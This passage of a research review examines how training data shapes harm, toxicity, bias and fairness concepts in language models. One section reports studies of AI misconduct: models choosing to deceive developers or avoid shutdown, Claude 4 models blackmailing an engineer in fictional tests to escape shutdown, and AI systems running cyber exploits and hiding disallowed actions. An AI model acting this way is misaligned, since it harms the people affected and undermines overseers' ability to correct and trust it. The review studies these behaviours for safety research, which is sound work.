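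The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, but training of large models usually stops before that. The Hessian of a large model is also far too big to invert, so every practical method simplifies it or leaves it out. In the example, leaving it out would put the wrong document first. Even exact values can mislead when the corpus is repetitive. If a thousand pages contain the same stereotype, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets a low score even though together they are responsible.

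Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on cases with a known answer. They chose a grammatical construction or a fact and trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences containing it. If only the full model learns the construction or fact, those sentences are responsible, and a good method should rank them highly. On average, the top-ranked sentences were relevant, but they did not always contain the construction or fact. The number that did varied with the phenomenon, the model's size and the method.

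This is a problem for anyone investigating a concept of harm. A document can rank highly because it shares some other feature with the test text, so a request for a bomb recipe might bring up cookery pages that begin with "How to make". Sindlinger and colleagues reduce the problem by subtracting a document's influence on a matched text:

$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^{+}) - I(z, s^{-})$$

For the bread recipe, *s*⁺ could be the request followed by the verdict "harmful" and *s*⁻ the same request followed by "harmless". If the documents with the largest difference were mostly dangerous instructions in the same grammatical form, that would point to the source of the error. But matched texts have similar gradients, so the difference between those gradients can be mostly noise. Brazilek and Dunn (2026) had a related problem in *Assert, don't describe*. Noise dominated the differences between their matched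 training passages, so they gave up on attributing value judgments to single documents.

Results from one method need checking with another. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody could pick whichever method supports the claim they want to make about the data. Retraining is the best check, but it took about 5,700 GPU-hours in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which traces grammatical knowledge.

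Chen, Luo and Pan did check their attributions this way. In the formula, they replaced the model's error on the test text with a measure of how well an induction head works, and they counted only that head's parameters. When they trained small Pythia models without the most influential samples (at most 10% of the total), the heads formed later or more weakly. Duplicating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random samples had no such effect.

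Chen and colleagues found that many of the most influential samples were repetitive code, XML and mathematical markup, which few people would have expected to be the source of a language skill. A component of the concept of harm could similarly come from text that has nothing to do with harm. The heads also eventually reached about the same strength with or without the influential samples, and they still strengthened noticeably when a random 95% of the training samples were ignored, so no small set of documents was indispensable. If grammar entered the concept of harm through millions of ordinary instructions, there may be no particular documents to trace it to.

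*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces a model's refusals to particular fine-tuning examples. It cautions that refusal is only a narrow part of safety. Models also represent harm and refusal separately, so its results about refusal may not carry over to the concept of harm.

### Projecting training examples onto a direction

An influence function needs a specific test text, but researchers often want to know what shaped a concept in general. Kowal and colleagues therefore replace the error on the test text with its score on a concept direction *v*:

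$$I_v(z) = \nabla\!\left(v^{\top} h(x_{\text{test}})\right)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

The result estimates how much a training example *z* affects the concept score of *x*_test. This is as slow as an ordinary influence function, but they also show how to simplify it. Leaving out *H*, and ignoring how the activations depend on the parameters, reduces the formula to the part of the training signal that lies along *v*. For a training example with prompt *x* and answer *y*, they approximate this part, up to a constant, by

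$$v^{\top}\left[h(x, y) - h(x, y')\right]$$

where *y*′ is the answer that the model would have written itself. This is the projection difference that Runjin Chen and four colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a difference of means between answers that show a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy, and answers that don't. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that screening training data with it can catch examples that ordinary content filters miss.

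Subtracting the model's own answer matters because training on a malicious example changes a model little if the model would have written it anyway. But generating those answers takes time, so an even simpler method, the vector filter, leaves them out and uses *v*ᵀ*h*(*x*, *y*) alone. On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the projection difference took 142, and the full concept influence took 1,170, not counting the time to prepare *H*.

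Kowal and colleagues tested all of these on fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were harmless and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, objectionable opinions or mistakes in arithmetic problems. Training on such narrow flaws can make a model malicious in unrelated conversations. They ranked the examples by their influence on an "evil" direction, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained the model. Another model then rated its answers as less malicious, and the full concept influence worked best. The faster methods were competitive when the examples resembled the behaviour, as with objectionable opinions. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic mistakes. A wrong sum doesn't look evil, so its activation may not lie along the direction, even if training on it pushes the model that way.

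Another test of the methods used OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by people. Training Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. When trained on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest, the model followed instructions equally well and had an evil score of 0.8. All three evil scores are very low, so the practical gain is small.

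For an audit, the main weakness of projection is that faults in the direction carry over to the results. The difference of means in the earlier worked example mostly reflected phrasing, so a vector filter using it would remove harmless commands from the training data before harmful statements. The results would also appear to show that the concept of harm comes from commands. Researchers therefore have to balance the examples used to compute a direction before they search the training text with it.

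### Retraining on altered text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on text that differed only in what it said about AI systems. One version was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text without the 9% of documents flagged by a list of AI-related terms. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations for one version and behaving well for the other. Each run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, and the other methods are meant to avoid such runs.

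The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned, such as deceiving the model's developers or avoiding shutdown. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The table gives the share of misaligned choices.

| Training text | Scenarios that the added documents covered | Other scenarios |
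|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| AI-related text removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the strongest result. The effect is large, and it is hard to explain as memorized answers because it extends to scenarios for which the model had read no special documents. The evidence that bad examples do damage is weaker. Random choices would give 50%, so rates of 45% and 51% may show only that a model has no clear preference. The filter removed neutral and favourable text about AI along with the unfavourable, so the drop to 31% doesn't isolate the effect of negative portrayals. Removing an equal amount of text about another technology would be a useful control. The reported margins of error cover different wordings of the prompt, not repeated training runs.

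Tice and colleagues studied what a model expects of AI systems, but the same design would work for a component of harm. One could rewrite the dangerous instructions in a training corpus as plain statements, retrain a small model on the edited corpus, and check whether grammar is still a component of its harm direction.

Brazilek and Dunn tested a version that takes less compute. They wrote 1,000 pairs of short passages about animals, each pair differing in one of ten features of writing, such as emotional vocabulary or hedging. For each feature, they fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on the 100 passages that had it and another on the 100 that lacked it. They then compared the probabilities that each model gave to two answers to each of 50 questions. One answer favoured animal welfare, and the other acknowledged the concern but reached a different conclusion. The two answers shared most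 of their vocabulary, so familiarity with words about animals could not explain a model's preference for one of them.

Nine of the ten features significantly changed the model's preference for the answer in favour of welfare. This preference, measured as the average log-probability per token of that answer minus that of the other answer, was 0.77 before any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on passages that expressed certainty left it 0.19 higher than fine-tuning on passages that expressed doubt, and explicit moral vocabulary left it 0.17 higher than neutral descriptions. Hedging lowered it by 0.14 and concrete sensory detail by 0.06. In Mistral 7B, nine effects had the same direction and six were significant, but the effect of certainty was only 0.01.

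The effect of certainty is striking because the passages need not mention morality. In one pair, sensors have either "conclusively confirmed" an animal in a ventilation shaft or only suggested that it might be there. This looks like a style of writing becoming part of a value judgment, though the wording of the answers may explain it instead. An answer that concedes a concern and then disagrees probably sounds more qualified than one that simply favours animals, and a model recently exposed to hedged text may choose the qualified answer for its tone. A test could separate tone from stance by including questions where the answer in favour of welfare is the hesitant one.

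### How much later training repairs

Pretraining can evidently change the effect of later assistant training, and not always in the expected direction. Tice and colleagues gave all their models the same assistant training, including about 150,000 safety examples. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action in 34% of the covered scenarios, compared with 9% for the model also trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

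Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training adopted different values because they had first been trained on different documents about the values they were meant to have.

Anthropic researchers found a similar problem in Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teaching Claude Why* that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats, while in these tests the models acted on their own with software tools. Without guidance for that situation, they argue, the models fell back on what pretraining had taught them about AI characters in stories. Two results fit this account. The models misbehaved more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude, and training on invented stories about well-behaved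 AI reduced the misbehaviour, although the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

Neither observation proves that pretraining was the source. A remedy can work without reversing the cause, and the name could have had its effect only because safety training had tied good behaviour to the name Claude. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues is more direct evidence that text about AI shapes such behaviour, though it used a much smaller model.

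*Teaching Claude Why* is more informative about repair. Training on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the tests, and in which the assistant behaved well, lowered the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised a user facing a dilemma, lowered it to about 1%. That result depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate was 19%. In separate experiments, documents about the constitution together with stories reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

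Later training can repair a great deal, but good results on one test don't show how far the repair extends. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in them. In situations far from its training, however, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic used the newer methods. Kutasov and colleagues report that Anthropic has applied those methods to every production model since Opus 4.5. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems had engaged in unwanted behaviour, including cyber exploits against real people and systems and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. If those AI systems included the newer Claude models, the methods did not solve the problem.

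All these studies of repair measured behaviour, which can change while a concept stays the same. For example, training a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on how it represented their harmfulness. Alignment training could likewise teach an assistant to answer bread requests in a chat while grammar remains part of its harm direction and still affects its judgments elsewhere. One could test this by extracting the harm direction from balanced examples before and after the training and comparing how much grammar contributes to it.

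## Whether contaminated concepts lead to distorted judgments

A model whose harm direction consists largely of grammar may still correctly judge that a bread recipe is harmless. Showing that a concept is contaminated therefore doesn't show that it leads to bad value judgments. Finding both contamination and mistakes in a model doesn't show this either, because nearly every concept has some foreign component and every model makes some mistakes.

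To be testable, the hypothesis could state that the size of a component, measured before anyone looks at the model's mistakes, predicts which judgments go wrong and in which direction.

### A test that the hypothesis could fail

The test needs four numbers for each item *i*: the model's judgment *m*ᵢ, a human standard *y*ᵢ, the item's score *c*ᵢ on the suspected component, and its score *k*ᵢ on the core of the concept with that component taken out. The researcher then fits

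$$m_i - y_i = \beta_0 + \beta_c\, c_i + \beta_k\, k_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The left side is the model's error. The coefficient β_c is how much the error rises with the component among items with the same core score. The researcher writes down its expected sign in advance and checks the fitted equation on items from another source. Finally, the researcher removes the component from the model's activations and checks whether the errors shrink more than they do after removing control directions.

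In this invented example, people and a model rate six comments for toxicity from 0 to 10. The suspected component is the name of a religious group.

| Comment | Core score | Names a group | Human rating | Model's rating | Error | Error after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
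| 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The average error is 3.25 for comments that name a group and 0.5 for the others, a difference of 2.75. The regression gives β_c = 2 and β_k = 0.5, so the name accounts for only 2 of those points. The other 0.75 comes from the model's general tendency to exaggerate toxicity, since the comments with names are also more toxic. Removing the component lowers the average error over all six comments from 2.33 to 1.00. If removing each of 200 control directions in turn never lowered it below 1.9, we could conclude that the name is a real source of error.

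The hypothesis fails if β_c is close to zero with a narrow margin of error, if it has the wrong sign, or if control directions do just as well. A non-significant β_c doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the component score may be noisy, which would pull the coefficient towards zero. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues that a probe's accuracy depends on the sample size, the shape of the representation and the share of texts that contain any evidence of the bias, so a weak probe can miss a component that is there. Noise in the core score has the opposite effect. If toxic comments name groups more often, the regression will attribute to the name some of the toxicity that the core score missed.

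### Identity words in toxicity classifiers

The fullest evidence comes from toxicity classifiers, which websites use to find abusive comments. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, examined a small neural network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. It gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In the training data, the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, the share of comments with "gay" that were toxic was

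$$\frac{0.03 \times 0.096}{0.005} \approx 0.58$$

"Atheist", by contrast, was about equally common in toxic comments (0.09%) and overall (0.10%). Researchers can use counts like these to predict, before training a classifier, which words should cause false alarms.

Dixon and colleagues repaired the classifier by adding 4,620 passages to its training data from Wikipedia articles that used the affected words harmlessly, until each word was no more common in toxic text than in non-toxic text of similar length. Going by the rounded figures above, roughly 370 of 640 comments with "gay" were toxic, so that word alone would have needed about 3,200 harmless passages. On 77,000 artificial sentences made by putting identity words into fixed templates, the average AUROC over ten training runs rose from 0.952 to 0.960. Adding 4,620 random passages instead lowered it to 0.946, so the extra text alone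 can't explain the gain. Performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

Dixon and colleagues also point out that a distorted score need not lead to unfair treatment. If a website deletes every comment with a high score, people who write about being gay lose their comments. If it uses the scores only to decide which comments a moderator reads first, their comments may appear sooner than other people's.

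### When the human standard is contaminated

A test of this kind is unreliable if its human ratings are biased. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, compared the labels in two collections of tweets with an automatic estimate of whether each tweet was in African American English. The estimate correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in one collection and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the other. A classifier trained on the first collection classified 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. Its overall accuracy was still higher on the African American English tweets (94.3% against 87.5%), because annotators had labelled so many of them offensive that a bias towards that label seldom counted as a mistake.

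Sap and colleagues then asked new annotators to rate 1,351 tweets. When the instructions drew attention to the dialect, the average rating of whether a tweet in African American English could offend anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some annotators may have given lower ratings only to avoid seeming prejudiced, but the original labels clearly depended on how much the annotators knew about the speaker.

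The regression defines an error as a departure from the human rating, so it can't detect a bias that the model and its annotators share equally. If both penalize a dialect by the same amount, every error is zero. An auditor can avoid this problem by using raters who know the dialect, or by comparing the model's ratings of two versions of a text that mean the same thing. Those ratings should match, whatever the right rating is.

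### An automated search for shortcuts

Dixon and Sap each started from a cue that somebody already suspected. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such cues. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. Statistical tests keep the patterns that correlate with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. The next step checks whether the trained classifier wrongly predicts that label more often when the pattern is present. Finally, GPT-4o edits texts to remove the pattern while keeping their meaning, a second model checks the edits, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's answer changes.

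They applied this to BERT, an older and much smaller language model that they had trained to detect toxicity in CivilComments, a public collection of online comments. The search began with 1,695 proposals and ended with ten patterns.

| Pattern | Change in probability of "toxic" after removal (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" | −66.8 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | −52.1 |
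| Terms related to racism or supremacy | −49.5 |
| Sexual orientation terms | −49.4 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | −48.5 |
| Social issues such as racism and sexism | −48.3 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | −46.3 |
| Religious keywords | −43.0 |
| Frequent use of "you" | −39.7 |
| Interjections | −24.3 |

The figures exaggerate the effect of each pattern because the edit removed all the patterns in a text together, and a comment that mentions race will usually match three or four rows of the table. In a stricter test that removed one pattern at a time, nine of the ten still had a significant effect on BERT.

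Insults have the largest effect, but most people would count them as part of toxicity. Ravuru and Srivastava make a similar point about film reviews, where their method found no patterns that the classifier relied on. They say they expected this, because words like "superb" are what a sentiment classifier is supposed to measure. By that reasoning the method should not have flagged insults either, but it can only detect that a classifier depends on a pattern. It may have left the sentiment words unflagged only because a review contains many other signs of the writer's opinion.

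The patterns were still useful for repairing the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained only its last layer, on comments selected so that each pattern was equally common in toxic and harmless ones. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among 16 groups formed by combining the two labels with eight identities. Using the nine patterns that had passed the stricter test raised it from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT, and using all ten raised it from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa, a related model. Earlier work that relied on hand-added identity labels had reached 70.1%.

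Repair can also go too far, leaving a classifier that wrongly flags fewer comments from people who mention their religion but misses more of the abuse aimed at them. With a different repair method, using the nine patterns instead of a list of common insults made BERT more accurate for all eight identities on harmless comments, but less accurate on toxic ones.

UNMASK also gives a reason to be careful about predicting what a classifier will use from its training data alone, because a strong cue in the data doesn't always have a strong effect on the classifier. In another experiment, the classifiers had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Of ten patterns in the training data, the one most strongly associated with a label, with an odds ratio of 10, was the only one that neither classifier was shown to use. Across all ten, the correlation between the published odds ratios and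 effects is about −0.37, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few patterns.

These studies test only the parts of the hypothesis that concern surface patterns in text and a classifier's output. None of them measured a component in the activations.

### Dialect and judgments about people

Large language models also judge people by their dialect. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024 that models described African Americans fairly positively when a prompt named their race, but still judged them negatively when only the dialect suggested their race. The gap was especially wide in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which had been trained with human feedback. That training may have changed what the models write about a named group without changing what they associate with the dialect.

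Later studies have replicated the pattern. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026), all 19 models rated texts in African American English lower for professional tone, and 18 rated them as more toxic. All 19 also rated the writers as less hireable, 14 of them significantly so. "Professional tone" arguably means conformity to the standard variety, so the lower ratings for it partly follow from the definition. That defense doesn't apply to toxicity or to intelligence, which 16 models rated lower.

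*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that ten models associated both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than the same content in standard American English. But standard Nigerian English, which is also spoken by Nigerians and has more prestige than Pidgin, was viewed more favorably than American English in some contexts. The models' judgments may therefore depend more on the prestige of a variety than on the identity of its speakers.

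It is less certain how much such ratings affect decisions about real people. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds stronger bias when a model compares two texts directly, as it might when ranking applicants, but leaves the effect on complete decision processes to future work.

Researchers have good evidence that dialect distorts models' judgments, but they haven't measured the component behind the distortion. They could extract a dialect direction from matched texts in each of many open models, measure its overlap with that model's direction for toxicity or competence, and check whether models with more overlap also penalize the dialect more.

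### Associations that don't reach decisions

Early research on word embeddings found the reverse case, a measurable association with little effect on behaviour. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared the association test of Caliskan and colleagues with the biases of systems built on the same embeddings, and found positive correlations only in very restricted settings. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) reports similarly poor correlations for models that compute word vectors in context. Another internal measure had seemed to predict biased behaviour well, but *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found that the correlation vanished (*r*² = 0.025) when the two were measured on different datasets.

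Some of these failures occurred because the tests measured one bias and were used to predict a different one. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the 2020 analysis with association tests built from the words in the tasks. The correlations became moderate to high for working out whom a pronoun refers to, but were still small or absent for detecting hate speech.

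*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports something close to the predictive test on eight recent models, using Chilean surnames. Each model first distributed 100 points over schools and universities of different status for a person with a given surname. Depending on the model, high-status institutions received 6 to 62 more points when the surname was typical of the elite than when it was common. The models then scored invented applicants with identical records but different surnames for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid. In five of the eight models, the effect of an elite surname was within 0.10 standard deviations of zero, a margin set in advance. None of the other three consistently favoured applicants with elite surnames.

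Across the eight models, the strength of the association had a correlation of 0.20 with its effect on decisions. With so few models, this estimate is very imprecise, and its 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. Also, no measurement could predict which decisions will be distorted when almost none are. The results for individual models are more informative. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, at 62 points, but practically no bias in its decisions. A model can evidently have a strong association without acting on it, at least when the applicants' records contain better evidence.

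Abdullah X measured the association from the models' answers. Fuentes and Mueller looked for one in activations in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026). They extracted an expertise direction from sentences like "I've studied this topic in depth for years". When they subtracted it, the share of job candidates that Gemma-2-9B would hire fell from 78% to 53%, so the direction can affect decisions. Demographic words changed users' scores on the direction even when the words had no bearing on expertise. Gemma-2-2B, for example, gave higher scores to users described as white or Black than to those described as Hispanic or Asian. Yet when names on résumés indicated race and gender, the three models' hiring rates didn't differ significantly between groups.

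The internal differences may have been too small to change many answers from "no" to "yes". The models' answers may also depend on other factors. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones, although steering with the direction strongly affected hiring in that model too.

Realistic tasks can reveal bias that simple tests miss. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found little bias in hiring decisions when the prompts were simple and included an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompts also gave a real company's name and a description of its culture, or asked the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. The null results for surnames and expertise may therefore not hold in actual use.

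Their study also includes the removal step. They extracted directions for race and gender from a separate, artificial dataset and, in the open models, set every activation's score on these directions to the midpoint between the two groups. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 percentage points in every case and usually below 1. The change had little effect on the models' decisions in settings that had shown no bias. This is good evidence that the models were using race and gender. But the bias always favoured Black over white candidates and women over men. A researcher who had first measured the usual stereotypes and predicted the errors from them would have expected the bias to favour white candidates and men.

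### Predicting an AI judge's mistakes

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to the full test with activations. They study language models that grade answers from 1 to 10, which developers use to evaluate and train other models. They changed the framing of answers to 4,500 questions but not the content. A note that most reviewers had disliked an answer lowered Llama-3.1-8B's grades by 1.6 points on average. A note linking the answer's author to a disliked group, such as extremists, lowered them by 0.9.

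For each kind of framing, they computed directions that separate the altered answers from the originals, and trained a simple predictor on the scores along these directions. They tested the predictor on three benchmarks they had not used to compute the directions or train the predictor. It distinguished grades that had dropped by at least a point from fair ones with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that saw only the text. Subtracting a direction brought biased grades close to normal, while subtracting random directions of the same length had at most a tenth of the effect.

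The main weakness is that Xu and colleagues computed the directions only from answers whose grades had moved by at least two points. Directions computed this way may partly represent a tendency to give low grades, whatever the reason. Another control suggests that they do, because using the direction for the wrong kind of framing had less than half the effect of the right one but still about three to four times the effect of a random direction. The predictor was also trained on past mistakes. The study therefore shows that a judge's mistakes can be predicted from its activations on new material, but it doesn't test a component measured in advance. Such a test would need directions computed from all the altered answers, including those whose grades stayed the same.

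Similar directions exist for other biases. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) studies seven biases in which a cue in the prompt sways the answer. The average AUROC on datasets not used to compute the directions ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models. Steering with the directions changed the answers.

Much higher accuracy figures are suspect. In *CogBias* (2026), a probe separated biased from unbiased prompts with 100% accuracy across 30 kinds of bias. But all the unbiased prompts began with an instruction to think carefully and keep to the facts, and the paper concludes that the probe had detected this instruction.

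### Emotion and preference in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Emotion is a harder case, because it is unclear whether an emotional component should count as contamination. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, then averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed the main directions along which emotionally neutral texts vary, to reduce the influence of unrelated features.

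They then listed 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping to defraud elderly people, and asked the model to choose between the two in every pair. The choices gave each activity an Elo rating, the kind used to rank chess players. The ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with the activities' scores on the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with their scores on the "hostile" vector.

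Steering also changed the model's choices. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read half of the activities raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Against a rival that had been its equal, an activity would win about 77% of comparisons with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile" one. Across 35 emotions, each emotion's correlation in the first experiment predicted its steering effect (*r* = 0.85).

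Most of this could be ordinary evaluation. Defrauding elderly people is a hostile act, and a model that avoids it for that reason judges much as people do. There was also no human standard for rating the activities, so the results can show that the vectors predict the model's preferences, but not whether they predict its errors. The steering results look more like distortion, because the ratings changed while the activities stayed the same. But the researchers added the emotion vectors themselves, and at a high strength, half the average length of an activation.

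Evidence from other models supports the view that evaluation of this kind is part of moral judgment. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, located the ten attention heads with the most influence on moral answers in each of 14 open models. The same heads were just as important for judgments of prudence, manners, taste and evidence. Their share of the effect on moral answers was 1.00 times their share on the other judgments (interval 0.92 to 1.07) when the prompts included the word "morally", and 0.90 times without it. The heads also responded to good or bad things happening to a person when nobody's conduct was in question, which makes it more likely that the component shared by the moral foundations isn't specifically moral.

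Liga and colleagues then removed these heads and tested the models on 400 scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of moral judgments. The difference between the models' answers to acceptable and unacceptable conduct shrank by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% after removing random heads. Removing general evaluation as contamination would therefore damage good moral judgments along with bad ones.

Emotion is easier to call contamination when its source is irrelevant to the judgment. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) adds positive or negative emotions to descriptions of everyday situations. Most models rated the conduct as more acceptable with positive emotions and less acceptable with negative ones. Of the people who rated 100 of the same situations, only one showed the full pattern. Judged against those people's ratings, the models' shifts are distortions.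 But an added emotion can also be relevant, since somebody who enjoys breaking a promise may deserve a harsher judgment than somebody who regrets it.

*Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the text the same. Each model wrote descriptions of two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. It then processed the descriptions again while the researchers added a pleasant or unpleasant direction to its activations for one of the zones. The researchers then turned the steering off and asked the model to choose a zone. In five of seven open models, pleasant steering shifted choices toward the steered zone and unpleasant steering shifted them away, with larger shifts when the steering was stronger. Steering along random directions had much smaller effects. The pleasant and unpleasant steering also changed the models' predictions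 of what another person would choose just as much, so the models seem to have treated the added valence as a property of the zone.

A value judgment can therefore change because of an emotional component with no basis in the text. This weakness may not come from pretraining, since the effect was almost absent in the base version of OLMo-2-32B and appeared mainly during direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Berg and Kaiser injected the emotion themselves, so it is unclear how often ordinary text attaches an emotion to something neutral.

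### Rival explanations

A component can predict errors without causing them if both have a common cause. Suppose comments that name a religious group are more often about politics, and a model rates all political comments too harshly. The name will then predict the errors even with the core score held fixed, but removing it from the activations will not change the ratings. This is the main reason to include the removal step.

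Removal can also mislead. If a model's ratings are generally too high, anything that weakens its evaluations will reduce its errors, and removing the heads that Liga and colleagues found would probably reduce them more than any random control would. The researcher should therefore also check the items that lack the component. In the invented example, the errors on comments 1 and 3 stay at 0 and 1, as expected if the removal affected only the group's name.

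A missing correlation is ambiguous too, because a model may have a flawed concept and correct for it before answering. When Abdullah X allowed the models to say that a surname wasn't enough to infer status, four of the eight always did so, although they had all produced status scores when forced. Writing out the reasoning doesn't reliably produce this correction. Karvonen and Marks found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for biased hiring decisions, and Xu and colleagues found much the same pattern of biased grades with and without written reasoning. Newer models that reason for longer may do better. One could test this by running the regression on answers given with and without reasoning. If reasoning corrects for the flawed concept, β_c should be closer to zero when the model reasons first.

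Finally, the concept may be sound and the error may arise later. *Represented but misread* (2026) separates how well a model represents the evidence in a text from how it turns that representation into an answer, and attributes changes in the second step to post-training. Value biases inherited from a reward model could enter in that second step. Poor understanding could also distort judgments. The overlap between harm and language features in Llama and Qwen suggests that these models might judge the same request differently in Hindi, but they might also do so because they know less Hindi.

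A harm probe trained on balanced examples can help locate the source of a distorted judgment. If the probe scores a request correctly but the model still answers wrongly, the error probably arises between the concept and the answer. If the probe and the model err in the same direction, and removing the contaminating component corrects both, the concept itself is the more likely source.

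## Auditing fairness and consent from start to finish

Researchers have mostly tested these methods on harm and toxicity, which have had labelled datasets for years. Fairness and consent raise their own difficulties, because psychologists now treat fairness as two concerns that can conflict, and because a person can say yes without consenting.

### Equality and proportionality

Suppose two people earn 100 dollars for a job, and one of them did 70% of the work. Splitting the money 50-50 respects equality but violates proportionality, and splitting it 70-30 does the reverse. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) developed a questionnaire with data from 25 populations and found that the two concerns are distinct. Equality covers equal treatment, an equal say, equal chances and equal shares. Proportionality requires rewards and punishments to match contribution, effort,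 merit or guilt. A person can care about both, so they are not opposite ends of one scale.

Skurka, Jarman-Miller and colleagues (2019), in *All Things Being Equal*, found two similar concerns in two samples of 1,499 American adults, but called them proportionality and equity. The word "equity" can mislead anyone who labels examples by vocabulary because, as Atari and colleagues note, it used to be another name for proportionality but means equal outcomes across groups in recent writing about social justice. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* reports that conservatives in the 25-population study scored higher on proportionality and liberals scored higher on equality.

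A single direction for fairness can hide this conflict. Suppose a model represents equality and proportionality on two perpendicular axes, and a division scores 1 on an axis if it meets that standard and −1 if it violates it. In the example, equal shares are at (1, −1) and proportional shares at (−1, 1). If a researcher's examples are split evenly between the two standards, the fairness direction is (0.71, 0.71) and both divisions score 0. The model then seems to represent the divisions as equally fair, although it represents both standards. If 70% of the examples concern equality, the direction becomes (0.92, 0.39). Equal shares now score 0.53 and proportional shares −0.53, so the model seems to represent equal shares as fairer, even though only the researcher's examples have changed.

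### What researchers have found about fairness in models

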